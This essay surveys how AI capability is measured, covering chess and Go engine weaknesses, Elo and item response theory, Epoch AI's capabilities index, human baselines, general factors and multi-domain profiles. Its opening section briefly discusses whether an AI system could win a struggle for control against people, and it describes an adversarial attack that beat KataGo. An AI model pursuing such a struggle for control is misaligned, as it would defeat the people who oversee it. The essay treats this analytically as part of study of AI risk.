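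The chess-engine comparison shows that people can confidently predict that a player will lose without predicting the moves. This argument is sound for chess, where they can base the prediction on many past games. The moves alone may not be enough to judge the gap in skill. In the parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a town chess player gives himself a 40% chance against a visitor who then beats everyone in town. An AI system acting in the world may have no comparable record of past performance, and people may not know what it is aiming for. The comparison can't establish that a particular system is capable enough to justify a confident prediction of defeat.

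Critics reply that chess is unusually favourable to skill because its rules never change, both players see the whole board, and there is no luck. By contrast, a brilliant forecaster may be much better than other people at predicting the weather two days ahead but hardly better at predicting it a year ahead. Luck matters most in a one-off contest, because a small advantage per round makes victory nearly certain only over a long match.

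Luck and hidden information don't rule out superhuman play, though. Poker has both, and in 2017 the program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. The objection that chess is closed is harder to answer, because poker is closed too. Neither game lets a player change the rules, bring in allies or switch off the opponent's computer, any of which could help either side.

Another reply is that a large enough material advantage outweighs skill. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates AlphaZero's rating at 3,500 and the value of a pawn at 200 rating points. Without its queen, AlphaZero should then play at about 1,500, so a grandmaster rated 2,500 should reliably beat it.

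The odds bots provide a partial test. In blitz, the estimate was far too low for a specialised program. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that people need to be close to international master level, or roughly 2,400, to break even at queen odds. With more time, people do much better. Kaufman, who is 78, says he generally loses to the queen-odds bot in blitz and generally wins in rapid games. The principle therefore holds, because a person with enough extra material and time can beat the engine, but the necessary advantage was much larger than people expected. The bots had also played hundreds of thousands of practice games against imitations of their opponents, and an AI system in an unfamiliar conflict might have no comparable practice.

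### Where superhuman programs fail

Stockfish can misjudge positions that a beginner understands. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example of a *fortress*, a position in which one side has more pieces but no way to break through. People can see that White will never make progress, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search gets close enough to a draw under the 50-move rule, which applies when neither side has captured a piece or moved a pawn for 50 moves.

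This also happens in real games. In an April 2025 game described in The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025), Stockfish rated its position against Leela as essentially a certain win. Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress, and the game ended in a draw after 132 moves, though Stockfish won the match.

A comment on the essay gives a plausible reason why this weakness persists. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes in games between versions of the engine. Fortresses are rare, so recognising them has not added enough strength to justify the extra code. A weakness lowers an engine's rating only to the extent that it affects results, so an engine can have a very high rating despite making errors that people find obvious.

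The essay concludes that an engine can dominate people without being better in every position, and that an AI system could likewise win a struggle for control while failing some puzzles that people can solve. The argument is convincing for fortresses, because a person who tries to reach one against Stockfish will usually lose first, but it is less convincing for weaknesses that an opponent can reach reliably.

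In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could easily beat the program. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo evaluated as safe until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Training KataGo against the attack did not fully remove the weakness.

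KataGo was still superhuman against ordinary play, but not against people who knew this trick. It scored less than 3% against the attacker, while perfect play would average 50% over both colours, so its exploitability was at least 0.47 points per game. It was therefore not top-class in Regan's sense, although its results against the best humans had not revealed this. Stockfish may be much harder to exploit, but its record against people can't show that either.

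## Putting models and tests on one difficulty scale

Elo ratings are calculated from matches between opponents, and a test question can be treated as an opponent. A model wins by answering the question correctly, and a question that many strong models get wrong must be hard. *Item response theory* (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, uses this idea to estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. The research institute Epoch AI uses a closely related method to combine 41 AI benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

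### How the scale works

In the simplest form of IRT, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

This is the Elo formula in different units. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.7. Someone who gets six out of ten on a hard test therefore gets a higher ability estimate than someone who gets six out of ten on an easy one, as long as enough other people's results link the two tests.

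Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the method to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the *latent capability* of model m, an unobserved quantity inferred from the model's scores. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals D_b scores 50%. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. The slope α_b controls how quickly scores rise with capability. If all of a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small improvement in capability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them.

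Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1, and one model scores 88% on it and another 27%. Since σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(−1) is 0.27, the first model is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and the second is one unit below, so they are three units apart. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart.

Suppose the stronger model scores 27% on a harder benchmark that also has a slope of 1. The harder benchmark must be one unit above that model and three above the first benchmark. A newer model that scores 73% on the harder benchmark is one unit above it, and therefore five units above the weakest model, although those two models never took the same test. The formula also predicts that the newer model would score 98% on the first benchmark.

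The slopes are unknown in practice, so a computer searches for the combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces the observed scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models give too little information for comparing the benchmarks with each other.

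Values from an early version of Epoch AI's index show why the links are necessary. OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, is harder than GSM8K and easier than FrontierMath.

| Model | Index | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 126 | 91% | 7% | |
| o1-mini (high) | 137 | | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | | 87% | 25% |

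Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but GPT-4o mini shares one with each, so the two can be compared indirectly. The comparison is weak because GPT-4o mini scored 91% on one test and 7% on the other, and large differences in capability barely change scores near the top or bottom of a test. The full index includes other benchmarks that strengthen the comparison.

### Fixing the zero and the unit

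The scores alone can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. The predictions stay the same if we add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a common-sense test about what pronouns refer to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

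Epoch AI stretches and shifts the public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One original unit equals about 24 index points. Percentage differences between scores are as meaningless here as they are for Elo ratings. The same gap makes GPT-5 "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the index and "46% more capable" in the original units.

The index uses each benchmark's average score because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Ho and colleagues point out that this means splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any new answers.

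AGI-Elo, a rating system from 2025, treats each test case as an opponent instead of averaging results across cases. A model gains rating points when it solves a case, and the case gains points when the model fails. The cases' ratings show how difficulty varies within a test, including the few very hard cases that an average can hide. But the system requires results for every case, and it can't rate a model precisely once the model solves them all.

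### Forecasts and accelerations

A scale that covers several years of models can show a trend that no single benchmark could. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability has risen by about 0.55 units a year since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. A year's gain is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the trend puts the best models at about 4.4 units by October 2028, three more jumps of that size.

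They also found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became common. Including the much sparser data from 2019 to 2022 lowers the trend to 0.42 units a year and the 2028 forecast to about 3.8, a drop of more than a year's progress.

The trend is less sensitive to which benchmarks are in the data. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped some at random, the median estimate was 0.54 units a year. They also compared recent benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with ones the companies ignore. If companies were training heavily for the first group, models should look more capable on it. Models did score higher there, but only by 0.12 units, or about two and a half months of progress, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

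The researchers tested whether the method could detect a sudden speed-up by simulating models whose capability began to rise twice as fast on a known date. With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected the change within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. A detection can therefore suggest when to look more closely, but it can't show that progress has sped up.

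On the real data, the method placed a change in April 2024, when the trend rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This was a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had set.

### The index in 2026

Epoch AI reports that the best index value has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. These models set records early in that period:

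| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top by November 2026. If the top score rose 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, the best models would be in the high 160s by then, though that is an extrapolation, not a published value.

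Old values can change because every new result goes into a joint fit of all the models and benchmarks. The early version of the index gave o3 a value of 144, below its entire later 90% interval. Uncertainty about the tests' difficulties and the choice of benchmarks can thus matter more than the interval suggests. On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model to get better-justified intervals and compare models directly. A Bayesian model starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it as results come in.

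Topping the index doesn't mean that a model can do a job. That same month, Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two, on some of its staff's tasks, and none of the models met the standard it expects of employees.

### Where people fall on the scale

The index has no human baseline, so it can't show whether a model with a value of 150 is better than an expert. In March 2026 researchers tried to add one. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* treated groups of people as if they were models and entered their published benchmark scores into the same calculation. These are the results for technical and scientific tests:

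| Group | Capability | Human scores used |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, MATH level 5 40%, OSWorld 72.4%, GSM8K 96.8% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 69.7% and 81.2%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | MATH level 5 90%, GeoBench 90% |

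On this scale, Claude 3 Opus is just above the skilled generalists, Gemini 2.5 Pro is level with the domain experts, and GPT-5 is at 2.81. These numbers aren't quite comparable with the original paper's, because the Policy Lab used a different benchmark to set the zero point.

The groups come out in the expected order, but the data is thin. The skilled generalists' score on GPQA Diamond is below the 25% expected from guessing, so we can infer little from it about how far below the test's difficulty they are. Their score on MATH level 5 comes from one computer science student. The experts' MMLU score is an estimate by the test's makers, and the 79.6% for PRBench Finance is how often experts agreed with each other, not how many questions they got right.

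The order also depends on which tests are included. The Policy Lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI and HellaSwag, because their makers had designed them to be easy for people and hard for AI. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the domain experts. Average people had taken many of the common-sense tests that models used to fail, and the method treats a high score on those tests as evidence of high ability. Experts had mostly taken hard science tests, on which even they lost marks.

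To check whether missing data caused this, the researchers assumed that experts and generalists would score 100% on tests where average people scored above 90%. Most expert groups then moved back above the average human, but the average human was still placed too high. More human data would therefore help, but it wouldn't fix the basic problem that the scale orders tests by how hard they are for models. One possible solution is to use separate scales for different kinds of ability.

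The top tier is the least certain because it has only two scores, one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and one from a top player on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken. The best models already scored well above 90% on MATH level 5, so the medallist's result can't explain why this tier is so far above them. The tier's 4.53 probably depends mostly on the GeoBench player's score.

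The Policy Lab extended the models' trend and estimated that models passed the average human in December 2022, the skilled generalist in February 2024 and the domain expert in May 2025, and would pass the top performer around October 2027. The 95% interval for the last date runs from May 2027 to March 2028, but it doesn't include the uncertainty about where top performers fall on the scale. At the original paper's pace of 0.55 units a year, an error of one unit in their position would move the date by almost two years.

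Models can overtake the human score on a single test much sooner. The committee's 35% on FrontierMath is the share of problems that about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists solved between them, working in teams for four and a half hours. According to the GPT-6 Astra results, a model has since scored 98% on the hardest tier of that test. The committee tier is therefore a poor guide to how current models compare with expert teams in mathematics, though this doesn't mean that the model has passed the top performers on every technical task.

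### Beyond the hardest test

Epoch AI notes that the index, like Elo, has no maximum. The available tests still limit how precisely the index can measure a very capable model.

With a slope of 1, a score of 90% puts a model 2.2 units above a benchmark's difficulty, 99% puts it 4.6 units above, and 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. The best fit for a score of 100% is an infinite capability, so the capability estimate for a model that gets everything right on every benchmark has no upper limit, just like the rating of an engine that wins every game.

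The calculation still gives a finite number because Ho and colleagues add a small penalty for extreme values. For a model that scores near 100% on every test, that penalty largely determines the result. Changing its strength could move the model far along the scale without making any of the predicted scores noticeably less accurate.

Errors in the answer key can also hide how capable a model is. If they limit a perfect model's score to 98%, the formula places the model only 3.9 units above the benchmark. Setting a lower maximum score for that benchmark solves this only if someone knows how many answers in the key are wrong.

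Similarly, when every model fails a benchmark, the results show that it is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think this probably makes their method overestimate the difficulty of the newest tests. The estimate becomes much more reliable once some models begin to score 20% or 30%.

Adding a harder test extends the index upward, much as adding a stronger engine extends a chess rating list. But a stronger engine can come from continuing the development that produced the first one, while someone usually has to write the problems for a harder test and establish the answers. Establishing the answers may be the more difficult part when the model is better than any human.

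If the best people answer every question correctly, the estimate of their ability has no upper limit either. Measuring *how far* a model is above them requires an accurate position for both, so the people would also have to take tests hard enough that they get some questions wrong. Few have done so, and hardly any have taken enough different tests to connect their results reliably.

### What sets the size of a unit

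The index can show that progress is linear only if ten points represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026) argued that slopes and turning points in charts of benchmark scores mean little unless the scores have natural units, which most lack. Gregory Lewis's essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026, extended the argument to indices like Epoch AI's.

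Lewis first argues that the S-shaped curve determines the size of the units. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% is, by assumption, the same gain as going from 88% to 95%. The normal curve similarly fixes the distance between ranks in IQ scoring.

Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that rises from 0 to 100% and then levels off. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-shaped curve. On the straight line, going from 50% to 73% is more than three times as large a gain as going from 88% to 95%. The two fit about equally well, so the scores aren't enough to tell which gives the right distances.

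Lewis accepts that this choice has little effect on the overall results. The models' ranks, which contain no information about distances, have a correlation of 0.97 with their original index values. A more serious problem is that the method assumes the curves for all benchmarks have the same basic shape and differ only in position and slope. Without that assumption, the results establish only the order of the models, and the distances between them could be almost anything.

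In Elo ratings, a given gap always corresponds to the same odds of winning. Different slopes also take away this useful property. One extra unit of capability multiplies a model's odds of success by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1, but by 7.4 on one with a slope of 2, so a unit doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the odds even on the tests themselves. Choosing tests with equal slopes would restore the property, but Lewis points out that the units would then measure the odds of answering test questions, not the ability that the questions are supposed to measure.

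The distances between models on the scale sometimes conflict with people's impressions. When Ho and colleagues included older models, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later progress less noticeable, or that the sparse early data was misleading. Lewis argues that there was never a good reason to expect the units to match how large an improvement seems.

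Epoch AI says that individual index values mean nothing by themselves and that other things people care about needn't rise in proportion to the index. But it also calls the scale linear, so that "in theory" a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis is right that the data can't establish this. The index is still useful for ranking models and predicting their scores, and neither use depends on equal distances meaning equal gains in ability. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the original method explained an average of 71% of the variation.

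### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The disagreement matters most for the apparent acceleration in 2024. Benchmark makers want to distinguish between current models, so they usually choose tasks that those models can partly do rather than a random sample of possible tasks. Many tests released from 2024 onwards covered mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Lewis suggests that the shift towards these subjects may have produced part of the acceleration.

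Progress on an index can seem to speed up when new tests change the weight given to each ability, even if no ability is improving any faster. Suppose models improve by 2 units a year at reasoning and 1 unit a year at everything else, and neither rate changes. An index that gives the two equal weight rises by 1.5 units a year. If new tests increase the weight of reasoning to 80%, the index rises by 1.8 units a year, which is a fifth faster.

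Lewis's evidence is that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. This is consistent with a change in the measuring instrument but doesn't prove it. Lewis mentions the simpler explanation that most of the tested models are recent and score so near the top of the older tests that the slopes are hard to estimate. The tests may also have changed in a way that the method corrected for properly.

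Epoch AI's best reply is that the acceleration also appears in other measures. Its report *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared how well different curves fitted to four measures predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index itself, a second index made only from mathematics tests, and the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The report attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

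The mathematics index is a useful check because a shift from other subjects towards mathematics can't affect it. But it doesn't fully answer Lewis's objection, because only one of its benchmarks, MATH level 5, is from before 2024, and its slope is flatter than the others. Lewis argues that METR's tasks have a similar problem, because the longer ones separate models more sharply than the shortest ones.

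The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Lewis thinks this supports the changing-tests explanation, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with a fairly flat slope. But one benchmark is weak evidence against three other measures, and it might not capture the improvement.

Reasoning models almost certainly brought faster progress in mathematics and programming. The claim that progress in general capability nearly doubled in speed is harder to support, because that figure depends on how much of general capability is mathematics and programming, and benchmark scores can't determine the right share.

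## One number or a profile across domains

The share of mathematics in an index matters because a model can be good at mathematics and bad at other things. In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues graded AI systems in ten areas worth ten points each. In 2025 GPT-5 got all ten points for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Researchers call such uneven systems *jagged*. They can be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that people find no harder. We learn little about such a system from one overall score unless its abilities tend to rise and fall together.

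### A general factor among models

Principal component analysis is a common way to test whether they do. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from one test-taker to the next, and the share of all the variation that this sum accounts for. If *K* tests all have the same correlation *r* with each other, then

share = (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

Five unrelated tests give 20%, and five tests with correlations of 0.5 give 60%. In people, the share is typically 40% to 60%.

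A single general factor explains more of the variation in test scores among language models than among people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that it explained 90% for 19 models scored on the same five benchmarks. Larger samples give lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models and ten benchmarks and found 75%, and Krakauer cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that found 66% for 591 models and 12 tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%, but up to three factors stood out from random noise in its data.

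Some of this agreement reflects improvement over time. Phones released over ten years would also have a strong general factor, because newer ones have better cameras, more storage and faster chips, even though these features don't depend on one underlying ability. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, the first factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so the trend explains far from all of the factor.

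Another possible explanation is that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size, measured by the number of parameters (adjustable values). Ryan Kearns argues for this in the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. When Kearns's analysis allowed size to influence several separate abilities, the dominant factor disappeared and the statistical fit improved.

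Krakauer also thinks the factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 on. Four models are far too few to establish a decline. Saturation could also explain the drop, because once every model scores above 90% on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise.

Even if models share a strong general factor, it may not be the one psychologists find among people. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies psychologists' statistical methods to models, calls the analogy with psychology "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". For example, a person who can answer doctorate-level science questions can almost certainly read a clock, but the same ability in a model is much weaker evidence that it can read one.

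### From one dimension to four

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the general factor leaves out. In the data behind Epoch's index, the first component accounted for about half the variation. The second gave positive weight to tasks such as operating a computer, and negative weight to understanding videos and to the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's. The component was barely larger than random data would produce, though it fits Anthropic's known focus on software agents.

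The post offers two explanations for the dominant factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters for superhuman systems because superhuman mathematics is evidence of other superhuman abilities only in the deep world. Epoch AI counts the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world. Good results on a task unlike anything in a model's training data would be evidence for the deep world, but outsiders don't know what that data contains.

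A single axis works even less well when it includes people as well as models. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had left out puzzles such as ARC-AGI, which are easy for people and hard for models, to keep average people from ranking above experts. In August 2026 it put them back and rated every model and human group on four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has its own weights for the abilities, and a model or group scores well only if its weighted sum exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. The lab named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

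| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | above all nine human groups |
| Agentic Capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | about level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | BoolQ, OpenBookQA | unknown, because no leading model has taken these old tests |

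On this estimate, models would match the domain experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and pass the top performers by mid-2028. The science result is less impressive than it sounds. The best model scored 81% on a chemistry test and chemists with doctorates scored 43%, which suggests that the test rewards remembering a whole field more than doing research in it.

The extra detail makes the results less certain. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated runs of the calculation at first produced different axes. To get one set of axes, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those four, the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence but about to pass every human group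 in agentic capabilities.

### Alfour and "strange intelligence"

When GPT-4 was new, Gabriel Alfour argued that AI systems have no IQ. Alfour saw nothing in AI like *g*, the general factor behind people's test scores, as AI systems kept gaining abilities in an order that surprised everyone. Programs mastered chess long before they could write an essay, and GPT-4 could write essays but failed to count the letter *i* in "inconspicuous". Alfour also worried that people who picture AI climbing a single scale expect to notice when it nears a dangerous level, and put off acting until then.

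A plausible reason for the difference is that nearly everyone has sight, language and a long-term memory, while an AI system can lack any of these entirely. GPT-4 scored zero for both visual and auditory processing in *A Definition of AGI*, which Alfour co-wrote. But more computing power and data improve many abilities at once, so they could play a role in AI similar to the one *g* plays in people.

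Part of Alfour's case was that AI skills lacked well-replicated correlations, but several studies have since found them. However, these correlations are between existing tests and don't show which ability will appear next. Someone watching for danger would want to know that.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to measuring intelligence on a single scale, in AI or anything else. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. There is no neutral way to list or weight all goals and environments, so if one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as reasonable will give it a very different number.

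They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains, subhuman in others, and prone, even where it excels, to errors that few people would make. They compare these errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Bizarre mistakes and high IQ scores are therefore both poor evidence of how capable a system is in general.

The choice of weights affects some comparisons but not others. A system that beats another in every domain scores higher whatever the weights. Different weights also give similar rankings if the abilities are strongly correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a single scale loses most information where correlations are weak.

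### How well one axis predicts rank

Current language models' scores on different benchmarks are fairly strongly correlated. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. If scores are roughly normally distributed, 0.73 means that for about 77% of pairs of models, the one that does better on one benchmark also does better on the other. For benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and programming, the median is 0.68, or about 75% of pairs.

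The correlation between benchmark scores is the best argument for a single axis, and a good one for rough rankings. It is weaker for a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that correlations are higher for benchmarks with sparse results over many years, because models separated by years differ on almost any task.

The defence also applies only to general-purpose models. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its domain. For example, the chess engine Stockfish is superhuman at chess but would score zero on most of the benchmarks because it can't process written questions.

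### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Researchers can rate what each question requires instead of averaging test scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a system of 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and different branches of knowledge. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

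The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models and estimated each model's ability on each scale by measuring how its success changed with the level of demand. In their example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. Comparing averages would predict success instead, since the system's abilities average 2.25 and the task's demands average 1.25. The demand ratings also predicted success on unfamiliar tasks better than the other methods the team tried.

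One scale, called volume, distinguishes long tasks from difficult ones. A model that gets 95% of simple additions right will get every answer right on a list of ten only about 60% of the time, although the arithmetic is no harder. Without this scale, a test made of such lists would make the model look worse at arithmetic than it is.

Unlike Epoch AI's index, ADeLe scores a model's abilities independently of which other models took the tests, and its scales have no upper limit. This makes it attractive for measuring superhuman systems. But the written descriptions of its levels stop at 5, and a person or model has to judge how demanding each question is, which will be difficult for questions that no person can answer.

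A 3 for reasoning and a 3 for knowledge also need not be equally impressive. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose to fix this by basing the levels on *p*, the share of the world's population that would answer correctly:

level = −log_B(*p*)

If the base *B* is 10, one person in 10 can answer a level 1 question and one in 1,000 a level 3 question.

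Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so the researchers gave language models real test results with descriptions of who had taken the tests, and asked them to estimate how the whole world would do. They checked the method by having the models estimate a full sample's results from those of one subgroup. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for simply assuming that everyone performs like the subgroup. On TIMSS, an international school test, the models made the figures worse. Their estimates had correlations of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results. Estimating results for the whole world is presumably harder, and there are no true figures to check those estimates against.

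The estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that ADeLe's levels are far from comparable across domains. Going up one level reduces the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 32 for volume but only about 5 for knowledge. At level 3, one person in 33,000 would then succeed for volume and one in 130 for knowledge. For comprehension, the factor was close to 1, so questions with higher ratings were hardly any harder for people.

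Like IQ, population-based levels have no human reference point beyond the best person in the world. With a base of 10, that person is at about level 9.9, because 10^9.9 is roughly eight billion. Romero and colleagues convert a share of people into a level using a curve they chose, much as IQ scoring uses the bell curve. They describe the result as a ratio scale, but level 4 is twice level 2 only in the sense that one person in 10,000 succeeds instead of one in 100, which doesn't show twice the ability.

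### Profiles with a human ceiling

*A Definition of AGI* takes its ten areas from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human mental abilities are related. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5's total included 10 out of 10 for reading and writing, 7 for reasoning about new problems and 4 for visual processing.

Full marks in an area mean the proficiency of a well-educated adult, so the score can't reflect anything above that. GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems but couldn't get more points for mathematics than GPT-5. The cap is sensible for Hendrycks and colleagues, who ask whether a system has reached human level in every area, because it prevents exceptional mathematical ability from making up for a lack of memory. They warn that even a system with 90 points could be severely impaired by a kind of amnesia, and recommend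 publishing the ten area scores along with the total.

They also warn that one strength can hide a weakness. A model that can't remember a software project from one day to the next may compensate by holding the entire project in its input. This works for a while, but it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 has a higher ceiling. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. The framework gives a system a percentile for each faculty, which can show that the system outperforms the average adult or even everyone in the sample, but not by how much. The paper profiles only hypothetical systems, and there are still few good tests for the four faculties named above.

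Both lists start from human abilities, so they can miss abilities that humans lack. Burnell and colleagues note that some AI systems can perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A profile of human faculties would not include how well a system does this.

### Choosing between uneven systems

Someone with three profiles may still have to pick one system. Suppose these are the scores, with the human baseline at 100 in each domain:

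| System | Mathematics | Writing | Memory | Average | Minimum | Rivals beaten in most domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 80 | 10 | 110 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| C | 120 | 90 | 40 | 83 | 40 | 2 |

A has the highest average score, even though it can remember almost nothing. B has the highest minimum score. If the systems are compared two at a time by how many domains each wins, C comes first, because it beats A at writing and memory, and B at mathematics and writing. Capping every score at 100, as Hendrycks and colleagues in effect do, would make B's average the highest instead of A's.

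These rules depend on different assumptions about the scores. An average makes sense only if a point is worth the same in every domain, and a weaker human baseline in mathematics could turn A's 240 into 2,400. Using the minimum requires knowing that 70 in writing is worse than 80 in memory. A vote requires only the order within each domain, which is all that many capability scores can provide. But a vote ignores the size of a lead, so A would still lose to C even with a mathematics score of 24,000.

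Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise between the average and the minimum. The *generalised mean* of *n* scores is

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_n^p) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

where *p* now sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. It is the ordinary average at *p* = 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as *p* falls towards minus infinity. Fourati averages the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1. This reduces GPT-5's score from 58% (one point more than in the table by Hendrycks and colleagues) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

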